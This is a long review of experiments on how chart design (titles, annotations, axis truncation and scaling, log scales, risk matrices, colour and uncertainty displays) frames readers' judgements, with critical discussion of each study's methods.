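The second study, with 660 people, used annotations written by 20 people with backgrounds in fields such as English and communications. Another 37 people rated how much each annotation unjustifiably favoured one side, and the researchers used these ratings to choose mildly and strongly biased versions. One strongly biased annotation was "Blue will double down this year to keep the lead!"

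If the text had no influence, about half of the predictions and half of the judgements about the author would agree with it by chance.

| Study and chart | Predictions that agreed with the text | p value | Author judged to be on the text's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, bars | 57.1% | 0.03 | 67.9% |
| First, lines | 50.6% | 0.85 | 61.5% |
| Second, bars | 56.0% | 0.08 | 70.0% |
| Second, lines | 58.2% | 0.02 | 71.4% |

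Together, the rows suggest a small but real effect on predictions, although they look inconsistent individually. Agreement averages about 55% and never falls below half. That average means a gap of roughly 11 percentage points between people who read text favouring Blue and people who read text favouring Green. The marks that Bearfield and colleagues drew on similar bars produced a gap of about 40 points, though in a different sample.

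The way the text favoured a side made little difference to readers' predictions. Agreement with the favoured side was 56.0% for titles and 51.7% for annotations (p = 0.39). It did not differ significantly between comparisons, descriptions and outside information (p = 0.40), and strongly biased annotations shifted predictions no more than mild ones. Researchers also use annotations to correct misleading charts, but the ones tested here were meant only to persuade.

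Readers were much better at identifying the author's side. Their judgements agreed with the text 82% of the time for strongly biased annotations and 60% for mildly biased ones. In the first study, agreement was 73% for annotations that added outside information and 58%, not far above chance, for those that just compared values.

The last figure helps explain why these results differ from those of Kong and colleagues, whose readers mostly saw no bias. Their titles stated comparisons and trends from the data, the kind of text that gave readers in the later study the weakest clues. Kong and colleagues also asked whether the information was neutral, while Stokes and colleagues asked people to place the author on a scale between two parties, which may prompt them to look for a side.

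People judged the author as more partisan when their own prediction went against the text, by 1.24 points in the first study and 2.03 in the second, on a scale that ran 25 points from the middle towards each party. This analysis was exploratory, and people made their own predictions rather than being assigned them, so the cause is unclear. Disagreeing with the text may lead readers to suspect the author, or readers who already suspect the author may discount the text.

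The two lines of work also used different tasks. Kong and colleagues asked people for the chart's message, which a title can supply directly, while a prediction requires people to extend the data themselves. Stokes and colleagues conclude that readers rely more on text when identifying the message and more on the picture when making predictions. A one-sided title may therefore change what people repeat to others more than what they expect to happen.

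### Titles on real news charts

Most of these experiments used charts that researchers had adapted or invented, but Lim, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Title Framing Influence Pattern Identification in Line Charts?*, used 50 real line charts, 24 from *The New York Times* and 26 from *The Wall Street Journal*. They recruited 47 people and analysed the answers of 42. Each person saw one chart at a time for up to 15 seconds and chose the pattern it showed from seven options: upward, downward, peak, valley, periodic, uniform or irregular. The researchers collected 2,087 usable answers.

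The researchers sorted the charts by title length and message type. Short titles had up to five words (18 charts), medium ones six to ten (22) and long ones eleven or more (10). Neutral titles named the topic (19 charts), statistical titles stressed numbers (23) and affective titles used emotional or evaluative language without numbers (8).

The patterns people chose varied with the title's length (Cramér's V = 0.19, p < 0.001) and message type (V = 0.16, p < 0.001). Lim and colleagues conclude that titles influence what people see in a chart.

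The design cannot support that conclusion, because each title came with its own chart. If newspapers tend to put long titles on charts with steadily rising lines, readers would choose "upward" more often for those charts even with the titles covered, and the statistical test would still find an association. To separate the effect of the title from that of the chart, researchers would have to show the same chart with different titles to randomly chosen groups, as Kong and Stokes and their colleagues did. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't isolate the contribution of each kind of title and recommend varying the titles independently in future.

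Their other evidence has a similar problem. For 9 of the 10 charts with long titles, more than half of readers chose the pattern the researchers considered intended. Fewer charts with short or medium titles reached that level. But the researchers had used the title, caption and article, as well as the shape of the line, to decide which pattern was intended. A title that influenced their decision could raise agreement without influencing any reader. The long-title group is also very small and may have contained clearer charts.

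The shape of the line affected readers' answers whatever the title. For 7 of the 11 charts with a very prominent feature, such as a tall peak, most readers gave the same answer even though the titles were neutral or short. Readers of irregular charts split between several answers, even when the titles were long and statistical. This fits the earlier finding that a caption about a minor feature doesn't override an obvious feature.

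The p values are also too low because the analysis treated all 2,087 answers as independent, although they came from 42 people looking at the same 50 charts. *Quick-View Takeaways* (2026), a short companion paper, acknowledges this problem. It reports the same numbers of readers and answers and the same test results, so it appears to describe the same study rather than add separate evidence. Its chart counts differ slightly, and it reports majority agreement for 8 of 9 charts with long titles.

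### An overall total or a single event

Researchers in political communication distinguish thematic framing, which presents general trends, from episodic framing, which presents a particular event or person. In *Comparing the Emotional Impact of Thematic Versus Episodic Framing in Visualization Text*, Sukumar, Porfiri and Nov (2026) compared the two in a preregistered experiment using charts of US mass shootings. They recruited 800 people and analysed the answers of 783.

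Three groups saw the same bar charts of mass shooting deaths and incidents from 2001 to 2024. The first group's title was "949 people have died in mass shootings since 2001". The second saw the same title plus an annotation marking the 2022 shooting at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. The third also saw the annotation, but its title was about the 19 children killed in Uvalde and described the shooting as one of many "devastating families since 2001".

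People rated their mood on a nine-point scale before and after seeing the charts, and used a five-point scale to rate how strongly they agreed that gun laws should be stricter.

| Text on the charts | Change in mood (95% interval) | Support for stricter laws afterwards, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Total deaths | −1.28 (−1.49 to −1.08) | 4.06 |
| Total deaths, with Uvalde annotation | −1.21 (−1.42 to −1.01) | 4.06 |
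| Children killed in Uvalde, with the same annotation | −1.77 (−1.97 to −1.56) | 4.11 |

The title about Uvalde lowered people's mood by about half a point more than the other versions (p < 0.001). The annotation alone made no difference, although people noticed it. Sukumar and colleagues suggest that some readers may not have known what happened at the school, which the title stated directly.

The experiment compared only one title of each type, and the episodic one also mentions children and uses the word "devastating". Either might upset readers more than a total would, even in a title that isn't about a single event. A thematic title giving the total number of children killed would be a fairer comparison. The two titles also contain different facts, so this is emphasis framing, and a stronger reaction to the death of 19 children does not violate invariance.

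Support for stricter gun laws did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.23). The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much the titles affected support by changing people's mood. This indirect effect was statistically significant, but it was only 0.013 points on the five-point scale. The analysis also can't establish that a worse mood caused the extra support, because the researchers randomly assigned the titles but not the moods. People who were already becoming more sympathetic to gun control may have felt worse.

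Readers also thought the version about Uvalde was more in favour of gun control, though the data were identical. As in the studies of annotations, the text affected readers' view of the communicator more clearly than their view of the issue. Readers' feelings changed but their support for policies did not, which resembles the result for social problems described by their good or bad share.

### Increases and decreases

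A caption that compares two groups can usually describe the difference in either direction. If patients on a new treatment recover more often than patients on an old one, a writer can correctly say that the new treatment increases recovery or that the old one decreases it. This differs from choosing between positive and negative outcomes, since an increase can be good or bad.

Lee, Bechler and Tormala (2025), in *Increase versus decrease framing*, found that people judge a research finding to be larger, more important, and more deserving of funding and publication when it is worded as an increase rather than a decrease. Stanford University's article about the work, *How perceptions shift based on research framing*, reports that the pattern held in several scientific fields and among people with PhDs.

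The researchers attribute the result to clarity, because something added is easier to picture than something missing. For example, it is easier to picture two paper cups being added to a stack of three than two being taken from a stack of five. Participants rated findings worded as increases as clearer, and this difference in clarity accounted for the difference in perceived size.

Some comparisons in the experiments are not strict tests of framing. In one, some participants read that playing the word game Wordle makes people more likely to donate to charity, while others read that it makes them less likely. These are opposite findings, so readers could reasonably react differently. The evidence is stronger where the wording reverses the direction of the same comparison, as in the recovery example.

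The researchers also looked at nearly 74,000 articles in 10 journals. Most used increase wording, and these articles received more citations. This does not show that the wording attracted the citations, because articles reporting increases may differ in other ways.

The experiments gave only the direction of each finding, and Tormala notes that exact figures might reduce the effect. However, the size of a percentage change depends on whether it is described as an increase or a decrease. If 40% of patients recover with the old treatment and 50% with the new one, the new treatment raises recovery by 25%, while the old one lowers it by 20%. The 10-point difference is divided by 40 in the first case and by 50 in the second. A caption worded as an increase therefore has the larger number as well as the clearer description. A chart showing both rates would let readers see the same 10-point gap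 either way, but the experiments did not test charts.

### Probability words as labels

Labels often describe a chance with a word, such as "rare" or "common", instead of a number. Some organisations define these words by numerical ranges. In the European Commission's terms for side effects, "common" means a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. NATO's intelligence doctrine has a similar five-level scheme.

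Readers do not interpret the Commission's terms as the definitions intend. Ancker and colleagues identified 12 high-credibility findings, from eight experiments, that compared the terms with the corresponding numbers. Four of the experiments measured both how large and how worrying the chance seemed. The reviewers rate the evidence as strong, and in all 12 findings the words made the chance seem larger, more worrying or both. This is probably because people ordinarily use "common" for things that happen much more often than one time in 50.

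For other probability words, the direction of the difference is harder to predict. One finding was that words made low probabilities seem larger and high ones smaller. Another was that a chance seemed smaller when described in words than when given as a percentage with a rate, and two other findings showed no difference. The reviewers still rate the evidence that words and numbers produce different impressions as strong.

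Printing a number beside a verbal label may help readers estimate risk more accurately. *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects* compared words alone with words and numbers together. People who saw only words gave higher and less accurate estimates of the chances, and thought the side effects more likely to happen to them. The differences were greatest for low probabilities. Ancker and colleagues consider the evidence on combining words and numbers insufficient, partly because of a finding that adding a word to a 1-in-X figure made the chance seem larger. Both results could hold if words raise readers' estimates and numbers lower them, in which case adding a number to a verbal label would correct some of the exaggeration.

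A label can also interpret a result without describing its probability. In one highly credible experiment, adding "normal" or "positive" to a test result amplified people's feelings and the probability they perceived, raising them in some cases and lowering them in others. The reviewers rate this evidence as weak because it comes from a single experiment. Labels such as "low" and "high" on the bands of a risk chart might have a similar effect, but the experiment tested only labels on test results.

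## Axis ranges, scales and colours

Numbers along an axis reduce framing effects less than a number printed beside a verbal label does, because people tend to judge the size of a change by how it looks. How large a change looks depends on where the axis starts, how tall the chart is, whether the scale is linear or logarithmic, and the colours.

### The lie factor

Edward Tufte, a statistician who writes about graphic design, measured exaggeration with the lie factor, which is the size of an effect in the graphic divided by its size in the data. Suppose a bar chart compares the values 50 and 55 on an axis that starts at 45. The bars stand 5 and 10 units high, so a 10% rise in the data looks like a 100% rise, and the lie factor is 10. On an axis that starts at zero, the lie factor is 1.

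For a pair of bars, the lie factor equals x / (x − b), where x is the first value and b is the number at which the axis starts. The second value isn't in the formula, so for the same first value, a given axis exaggerates small and large changes equally. *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2020) reproduces a Fox News chart that compared tax rates of 35% and 39.6% on an axis starting at 34%. The second bar was nearly six times as tall as the first, and the lie factor was 35.

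The formula also shows that one axis can exaggerate some comparisons more than others. Suppose sales rise from 100 to 150 in one shop and from 50 to 70 in another, which is growth of 50% and 40%. If the axis starts at 40, the first shop's bars grow by 83% and the second shop's by 200%, so the second shop appears to have grown faster.

Long and Kay (2024), in *To Cut or Not To Cut?*, tested truncated axes on grouped bar charts of this kind and found that the harm depends on the task. Truncation did not affect how well people compared or estimated the difference between two bars. It also made little difference to judgements of relative growth when it was monotonic, meaning roughly that it kept the comparisons in the same order. Non-monotonic truncation, as in the shop example, very probably made those judgements worse.

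### Truncated axes and severity

Correll and colleagues studied how severe people judged a change to be, rather than how accurately they read it. In the first of three online experiments, 40 people each rated 48 charts, half bar charts and half line charts. Each chart showed two or three percentages that rose or fell by 12.5 or 25 points in total, on an axis that started at 0%, 25% or 50%. People used a five-point scale to rate either how different the first and last values were or how quickly the values were changing.

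Ratings rose with each step of truncation (p < 0.0001). Starting the axis at 25% instead of 0% added 0.36 points on average, about five times the effect of changing the question. Bars and lines received similar ratings at every level of truncation, so the experiment did not support the view in many design guides that truncation is safer in line charts. The writer Alberto Cairo, for example, usually advises a zero baseline where height or length represents the value, as in a bar, but not where position and angle do, as in a line.

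Most participants understood truncation. In a graph literacy test at the end, 78% correctly answered the question about a truncated axis, and 45% mentioned the axes without being asked. Correll and colleagues therefore tested whether marking the break would help. In the second experiment, 32 people rated unmarked truncated bars, bars with a visible gap near the bottom, and bars that faded out at the base. Neither marking reliably lowered the ratings, but the overall test was borderline (p = 0.05) and the sample was small, so a slight benefit remains possible. The experiment did not test a written warning, which is more explicit than a gap in a bar.

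In the third experiment, 25 people had to type in the values of the first and last bars before rating the change. They estimated the size of the change about equally well wherever the axis started (p = 0.96), but still rated it as more severe when the axis started higher (p = 0.003). Evidently, people can read a truncated chart correctly and still get a stronger impression of the change.

The effect may be smaller when charts show a real subject. These charts had no topic, so the look of a change was almost the only guide to its severity. Correll and colleagues expect the subject to matter. Each session also began with eight practice charts covering the full range of slopes and axis starts, which may have encouraged people to rate the charts relative to one another.

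### Changes that a zero baseline hides

Darrell Huff, in *How to Lie with Statistics*, called charts with truncated axes "Gee Whiz Graphs" and advised starting all charts of positive values at zero. But a zero baseline can mislead too. In 2015 *National Review* tweeted a chart of average global temperature on an axis from −10 to 110 degrees Fahrenheit, which made more than a century of warming look almost flat.

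The lie factor can't settle a dispute about this chart, because zero on the Fahrenheit scale is arbitrary. A rise from 57°F to 58.5°F is 2.6% in Fahrenheit, 6% in Celsius and 0.3% in kelvins, so there is no single "size in the data" to divide by. Even where zero means something, a small change may matter a great deal. A 2% move in a share price can make or lose someone a fortune, but it would barely show on a chart that starts at zero. Tufte himself recommended that charts of values over time use a baseline that shows the data. The journalist Chad Skelton proposed starting most line charts at zero unless zero is arbitrary or the baseline would hide a small but important change.

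Correll and colleagues conclude that designers cannot avoid deciding how large a difference should look. They cite an experiment by Witt that offers some guidance. People made the fewest errors classifying effect sizes when the vertical axis covered 1.5 standard deviations. On such an axis, a small effect (d = 0.2) takes up 13% of the height, a medium one (0.5) a third, and a large one (0.8) just over half, so the effects look roughly as large as their conventional labels suggest.

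This rule suits comparisons between group averages, where researchers know the standard deviation. It doesn't help with charts of a single risk or a running total of deaths. It also scales the chart to the statistical size of a difference, but a statistically small difference in death rates may matter more than a large one in satisfaction scores.

### Stretching one axis

When a chart plots options on two attributes, the designer can stretch one axis and compress the other. Sun, Li and Bonini (2010), in *Attribute salience in graphical representations affects evaluation*, showed 193 students two scholarships as points on a graph of money against waiting time. Scholarship A paid less but came sooner than scholarship B. The values were the same for everyone, but some students saw a much longer waiting-time axis. Students rated each scholarship from 1 to 9.

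| Experiment | Axis that the design favoured | Rating of A (sooner) | Rating of B (more money) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waiting time | 6.89 | 5.99 |
| 1 | Money | 6.27 | 6.20 |
| 3 | Waiting time | 6.17 | 6.53 |
| 3 | Money | 5.85 | 6.93 |

In the first experiment, students clearly preferred A when the waiting-time axis was long, and rated the two about equally when it was short. But the long axis had 15 tick marks and the short one had 3, and waiting time was always horizontal, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of length. The effect persisted in the third experiment, with 211 students, which used nine tick marks on every axis and swapped the attributes between the horizontal and vertical axes for about half of each group. In both experiments, stretching an axis moved the gap between A and B by about 0.3 standard deviations, based on the published test statistics.

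The second experiment used four job candidates with scores for technical knowledge and human relations. Candidate A scored 30 and 80, and candidate D scored 90 and 20. When the technical axis was the longer one, D's rating rose from 4.61 to 5.44 and A's fell from 4.89 to 4.26. The ratings of the other two candidates, whose scores were more balanced, did not change significantly.

Sun and colleagues attribute the effect to salience: a wide gap between two points attracts attention, and people give more weight to what they attend to. A reader might also reasonably take a longer axis as a hint that the attribute matters more, in which case the chart would have conveyed information. Sun and colleagues tested this in the third experiment by asking students how important money and time were, and found no sign of it. Since every version had the same numbers on its axes, they describe the result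 as a breach of the invariance principle.

### Investors' line charts

Making a line chart taller steepens every rise and fall, just as truncating its axis does. Investors often judge a share by the shape of its price line, so the effect could matter to them. Booth, Gibbins and Galanis (2018), in *Representation Effects and Loss Aversion in Analytical Behaviour*, asked 300 people online to choose between pairs of invented stocks after seeing 30 days of prices. One group saw two ordinary charts side by side, another saw two taller charts, and a third saw both lines on one tall chart. The table shows the percentage who chose stock B.

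| Stock A | Stock B | Two ordinary charts | Two tall charts | One tall chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | Volatile gain | 15 | 18 | 23 |
| Steady loss | Volatile loss | 92 | 97 | 98 |
| Steady, lower return | Volatile, higher return | 63 | 70 | 92 |
| Volatile, lower price throughout | Volatile, higher price throughout | 50 | 54 | 70 |

Putting both lines on one chart had the clearest effect. The two stocks in the third row covered very different price ranges, and each separate chart had its own axis, so a reader who didn't check the axes could easily miss how much better B had done. On a shared axis, the gap was obvious. Among the 257 people who had correctly identified the higher return and the higher risk in practice questions, the association between display and choice was moderate (Cramér's V = 0.33, p < 0.0001).

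The evidence on height alone is much weaker. People who saw taller charts chose B more often in every row, but only by three to seven points, and with about 100 people in each group, differences that small could easily be chance. The four rows are also not independent tests, because the same people answered all four questions. Booth and colleagues suspect that a taller chart magnifies the peaks and that people extrapolate from them. If so, readers apparently took the bigger peaks more as a sign of profit than of danger, since they did not avoid the volatile stock. Correll and colleagues cite research by Berger, who found that steeper lines made a worsening trend seem more threatening.

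### Linear and logarithmic scales

Equal distances represent equal amounts on a linear axis and equal ratios on a logarithmic one, so on a logarithmic axis the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. Something that grows by a constant percentage curves upwards ever more steeply on a linear axis but forms a straight line on a logarithmic one, and the slope shows the growth rate. Epidemiologists like logarithmic charts for this reason, and in 2020 newspapers used both linear and logarithmic charts to show the spread of COVID-19.

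Whether a logarithmic scale helps readers depends on the question they are answering. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) gave 95 students in Lithuania a chart of invented daily cases in Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale.

| Question | Correct, linear scale | Correct, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
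| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| When did Spain's daily cases increase more? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change? | 93% | 54% |
| Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

The first three questions ask readers to describe what the chart shows, and many people answered them as if the logarithmic axis were linear. A point halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 represents about 316, but many took it for 500. The fourth question asks for a prediction. The Czech outbreak was following the same course as Spain's, only later, and the two lines looked alike on the logarithmic scale. On the linear scale, the early Czech cases looked small and slow, like Finland's. Computer science students did no better than students of foreign languages. Both groups' estimates of Czech cases for day 10 were too low with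 the linear chart and too high with the logarithmic one.

*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* also found that people predicted growth better on a logarithmic scale, at growth rates of around 31%. The range of the vertical axis affected predictions on linear charts but not on logarithmic ones, so the logarithmic scale removed a framing effect that designers can cause by choosing where an axis ends.

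An experiment with real data reached the opposite conclusion about prediction. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,074 US residents the national death toll up to 18 April 2020. They asked participants in which of two weeks deaths had risen more, then asked a similar question about an invented infection. Participants also forecast total deaths a week ahead, and the researchers compared these forecasts with a statistical model's. The percentages below are calculated from the published regression coefficients.

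| Answer | Linear scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about COVID-19 deaths | 84% | 41% |
| Correct about the invented infection | 92% | 10% |
| Forecast within the model's 95% interval | 41% | 30% |
| Forecast outside the model's 99% interval | 53% | 64% |

The difference in forecasts probably reflects the stage of the epidemic. Deaths rose from 39,014 to 54,256 in the week people were asked about, or about 5% a day. Over one week, growth at that pace looks nearly straight on a linear chart, so a reader could extend the line. On the logarithmic chart, the answer lay in the wide space between 10,000 and 100,000, where people often misread values. A logarithmic scale seems to help people foresee rapid growth but confuse them when they need an actual number.

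### Worry and policy support

Romano and colleagues also report that the scale changed people's attitudes. People who saw the linear chart were more worried about the health crisis than those who saw the logarithmic one, and wanted non-essential businesses to stay closed for longer. But they supported the closures less strongly and said they would wear masks less often. Romano and colleagues suggest that the flatter logarithmic line made people think the crisis was at its peak, so they favoured strict measures for a short time.

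These results depend heavily on the statistical analysis. The table gives the p values for the effect of the scale with and without the control variables.

| Response | Linear group, with controls | p value without controls | p value with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about the health crisis | More worried | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Support for closing businesses | Less support | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| Days until businesses reopen | 15 days longer | 0.46 | 0.04 |
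| Wearing a mask | Less often | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Support for a tax to fund masks | More support | 0.78 | 0.046 |

The controls included people's answers to the comprehension and prediction questions, which the scale had changed. Adjusting for something the treatment changed can create a difference between groups that are otherwise alike. Since the researchers assigned the charts at random, the comparison without controls is the safer estimate. It shows a slight tendency towards more worry with the linear scale and no detectable effect on policy views.

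Two other experiments reached different results. In *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, William Ryan and Ellen Evers found that people who saw logarithmic charts thought COVID-19 less dangerous, supported policy interventions less and were less inclined to take precautions. Education reduced these effects but did not eliminate them. In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,500 Canadians between 3 and 5 April 2020, showing them a linear chart of cases, a logarithmic one or no chart. They found essentially no difference between the three groups in support for stay-at-home orders or in when people expected to return to work.

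The Canadian experiment is weak evidence that the scales are interchangeable, because seeing a chart made no difference compared with seeing none. Support also had little room to rise, since 54% of people chose the top score of 10. Sevi and colleagues suggest that people had already made up their minds, or had seen so many such charts that they learned nothing new from another. The scale may well influence attitudes early in a crisis, before opinions settle, but none of these experiments tested people who were new to the subject.

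### Risk ladders

A risk ladder marks a probability on a vertical scale, often beside other risks for comparison. Because health risks range from one in a million to near certainty, designers often make the scale logarithmic, which spreads out the small risks and places all but the smallest higher than a linear scale would. For example, a 12% risk sits 77% of the way up a logarithmic ladder from 0.01% to 100%, but only 12% of the way up a linear ladder from 0% to 100%.

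In the Making Numbers Meaningful review, Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that a horizontal logarithmic number line makes a chance seem larger and more worrying than a 1-in-X figure does, even though 1-in-X figures also tend to make chances seem large. But the lines in these experiments also showed the probabilities of other events, so the reviewers cannot tell whether the line itself or the comparisons caused the effect. Linear number lines did not change perceptions or feelings compared with percentages, though the reviewers rate this evidence as weak.

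*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports an experiment that varied only the scale and the number format. Each participant saw an imaginary person's risk of dying from COVID-19 marked on a ladder. The researchers expected the logarithmic ladder to make the risk seem greater because it places the marker higher. Among participants shown a 12% risk, however, perceived risk averaged 40.5 out of 100 on the logarithmic ladder and 38.9 on the linear one (p = 0.30). Worry was also similar, at 4.28 and 4.10 out of 7 (p = 0.13). About 900 people saw this level of risk, enough to reliably detect an effect of d = 0.3, so any effect the experiment missed was probably small. Writing the risk as 120 out of 1,000 instead of 12% made much more difference, raising perceived risk by about 7 points (d = 0.35).

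The experiment also included a 0.1% risk, but a mistake in the graphic kept the researchers from analysing it. The choice of scale might matter more at 0.1%, which is practically at the bottom of a linear ladder but a quarter of the way up the logarithmic one described above. Another experiment from the same project, with 700 participants, supports the idea that comparisons matter. Some participants saw a 2% risk on a logarithmic ladder that also showed the risks for average people aged 50, 70 and 85. They rated the risk slightly lower than participants who saw the ladder without these ages did (d = 0.22), but were no less worried. The number lines in the review, which used different comparisons, raised perceived risk instead.

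### Risk matrices

Organisations often sort risks with a risk matrix, a grid with probability along one side and impact along the other. The rows and columns are usually evenly spaced even when each level is many times larger than the last, so the grid can be logarithmic without looking it. Suppose probability levels 1, 2 and 3 stand for 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and impact levels 3, 4 and 5 stand for losses of £100,000, £1 million and £10 million. A 10% chance of losing £100,000, a 1% chance of losing £1 million and a 0.1% chance of losing £10 million all have an expected loss of £10,000, but a manager who multiplies the level numbers gives them scores of 9, 8 and 5.

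*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested matrix designs in two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. Matrices were not always better than text. When the underlying scales were not linear, people understood the matrix better if its labels rose by multiplication (1, 10, 100) instead of in equal steps (1, 2, 3). Making the cells grow in size also helped, but less.

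Most risk matrices also have coloured cells, often green for low risks, amber for medium and red for high. The colours divide a gradual scale into a few steps. The Winton Centre, a risk-communication group at the University of Cambridge, found that people favour changes that cross a colour boundary. For example, they would tend to choose moving one risk down a cell from red to amber over moving another down a cell within amber, even if the benefit were equal. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this bias, and they are also the most likely to use risk matrices. The centre therefore advises against colour in matrices meant to inform rather than persuade.

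The bias is a mistake only if the boundary has no meaning of its own. If an organisation's rules require action on every red risk, moving a risk out of the red has a real consequence. *Color and Risk Evaluation*, a blog post about a 2023 paper by Proto and colleagues on coloured matrices, similarly suggests that colour may suit matrices that mark the level at which people should act. Avoiding colour matters more when no numerical cut-off separates the categories, because the choice of colour for each cell is then arbitrary.

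### Colour and feeling

Colour can affect how people feel about a chart even when the chart has no topic. Blair, Wang and Perin (2024), in *Quantifying Emotional Responses to Immutable Data Characteristics and Designer Choices*, asked people to rate how pleasant and how intense their feelings were while looking at such charts. In one study, 49 people saw scatterplots with a rising, flat or falling trend in a bright "exciting" palette, a "calm" one or grey. Feelings were most pleasant and most intense for rising trends and least for falling ones, but the palette made a bigger difference than the trend. People rated grey as both unpleasant and low in intensity, so it was not a neutral choice.

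Blair and colleagues offer guidance for designers who want to offset the gloom of a falling line or emphasise it. But the subject of a disease chart produces feelings of its own, and these studies can't show how much colour adds to them. The studies also measured general mood, not how likely or serious a reader thinks something is.

Designers commonly use red for danger, but the evidence that red by itself changes judgement is mixed. *Beyond Associations Between Color and Emotion* reviewed experiments on colour in various tasks, including tests of the well-known claim that briefly seeing red harms test performance. Of 50 results in the main group of studies on that claim, 28 showed no effect and 7 were mixed. Results on risky and impulsive decisions were also inconsistent, with 17 positive, 5 negative and 13 unclear. Most of these tasks did not involve charts. On a map of disease rates, the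 designer also decides which rate gets the darkest red, much like deciding where an axis ends. Blair and colleagues compared whole palettes, so their results don't show how that choice affects readers.

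## How uncertainty is drawn

Charts of averages and forecasts often show uncertainty, for example with a thin line above and below each point. Lines that look the same can mean very different things. Designers also tend to fit the axis to the lines, so choosing shorter lines usually narrows the axis range too.

### Averages and individuals

Suppose 400 students take an old course and another 400 take a new one. Their average test scores are 100 and 105, and the standard deviation in each group is 20.

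The averages are uncertain because a different 400 students would have produced slightly different ones. Statisticians measure this with the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of students. Here it is 20/√400, or 1 point. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 2 points, on either side of the average.

Individual students' scores vary far more than group averages do. If scores follow a bell curve, about 95% of students score within 1.96 standard deviations, or about 39 points, of their group's average. A line covering this range shows a 95% prediction interval. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, call uncertainty about an average "inferential uncertainty" and variation between individuals "outcome uncertainty".

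| | Old course | New course |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 100 | 105 |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 98 to 102 | 103 to 107 |
| 95% prediction interval for one student | 61 to 139 | 66 to 144 |

The confidence intervals don't overlap, so the new course looks clearly better, but the prediction intervals overlap almost completely. If one student is picked at random from each course, the difference between their scores averages 5 points in favor of the new course, with a standard deviation of √(20² + 20²), or about 28, so the student from the new course scores higher only about 57% of the time. Testing 40,000 students per course would shrink the confidence intervals to 0.2 points either side of the mean but leave the 57% unchanged.

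A reader who knows the sample size can convert one kind of line into the other, in this case by multiplying its length by 20. But the lines on charts aren't always explained. Hofman and colleagues cite a review of articles published in *Nature Methods* in 2012, in which 49% of error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations and 5% had no explanation. Readers also have their own ideas about what error bars mean. In *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, one student said that error bars mark the highest and lowest data points, while another thought they meant that the data were "statistically significant".

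### How readers judge a treatment

Hofman and colleagues used an invented game to test how the choice of interval affects judgement. Players slid a boulder across ice against an equally skilled opponent, and whoever slid it further won 250 "Ice Dollars". Players could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average instead of 100, with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres. The effect size is about 0.25, which gives a 57% chance of winning, as in the example of the two courses.

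The researchers recruited 2,400 people online and analysed the answers of 1,743. They excluded most of the others for not putting the chance of winning with the standard boulder at 50%. Half the participants saw confidence intervals and half saw prediction intervals. Those who saw confidence intervals thought they would win 86% of the time with the special boulder, compared with 67% for those who saw prediction intervals (d = 1.29). They also offered an average of 80 Ice Dollars to rent it, compared with 50.

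Both groups offered too much. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 57% is worth 17.5 Ice Dollars (250 × 0.07) to someone who wants only to maximise average winnings. Participants may have anchored on 250, where the offer slider started, but this can't explain the difference between the groups, since both used the same slider.

Some participants also read a caption describing both kinds of interval. The caption narrowed the gap in average offers to 72 versus 54. The difference between the groups' estimates of the chance of winning fell from 1.29 to 0.40 standard deviations.

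The first experiment could not separate the effect of the intervals from that of the axis, because the chart of confidence intervals also had a truncated axis. It ran from 99 to 105 metres, while the other chart's ran from 70 to 130. A second experiment, with 1,830 people in the analysis, added confidence intervals on the wider axis and hypothetical outcome plots, which are animations where each frame shows one randomly drawn result for each boulder.

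| Display | Average offer, small effect |
|---|---|
| Confidence intervals, narrow axis | 88 |
| Confidence intervals, wide axis | 70 |
| Prediction intervals | 52 |
| Animated outcomes | 49 |
| Value to a player maximising average winnings | 17.5 |

Widening the axis halved the gap in offers between the two kinds of interval but did much less to correct people's estimates of their chance of winning. The short lines of the confidence intervals evidently misled people even on a suitable axis. When people later drew the distances they expected from 100 slides, those who had seen confidence intervals got the averages about right but drew distances that varied far too little.

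Confidence intervals also made people less sensitive to the size of the effect. When the special boulder's chance of winning was 76% rather than 57%, people who saw prediction intervals or animations raised their estimates by 10 percentage points, while those who saw confidence intervals raised theirs by 3, partly because many of their estimates were already close to 100%.

*An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports the same mistake among experts in three preregistered experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and tenure-track academics. Participants judged the size and importance of identical findings, shown with inferential uncertainty, outcome variability or both. Those who saw only inferential uncertainty significantly overestimated the effects. Showing both made the judgements more accurate without changing people's other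 impressions on average.

Statistical tables can have a similar effect. Soyer and Hogarth (2012) gave 257 academic economists the usual output of a regression, a method that predicts one quantity from others, and asked them to judge the probability of various outcomes. The economists thought outcomes were more predictable than the model justified, and many ignored the error term, which describes how much individual cases differ from the prediction.

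### What the 57% figure does not measure

The 57% in the course example is a probability of superiority, which compares two different people picked at random, one who took the new course and one who didn't. It doesn't compare the same person with and without the course. In *Confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority* (2023), Dean Eckles argues against reading it as the share of students who benefit. If the new course added exactly 5 points to every student's score, everyone would benefit and the figure would still be 57%.

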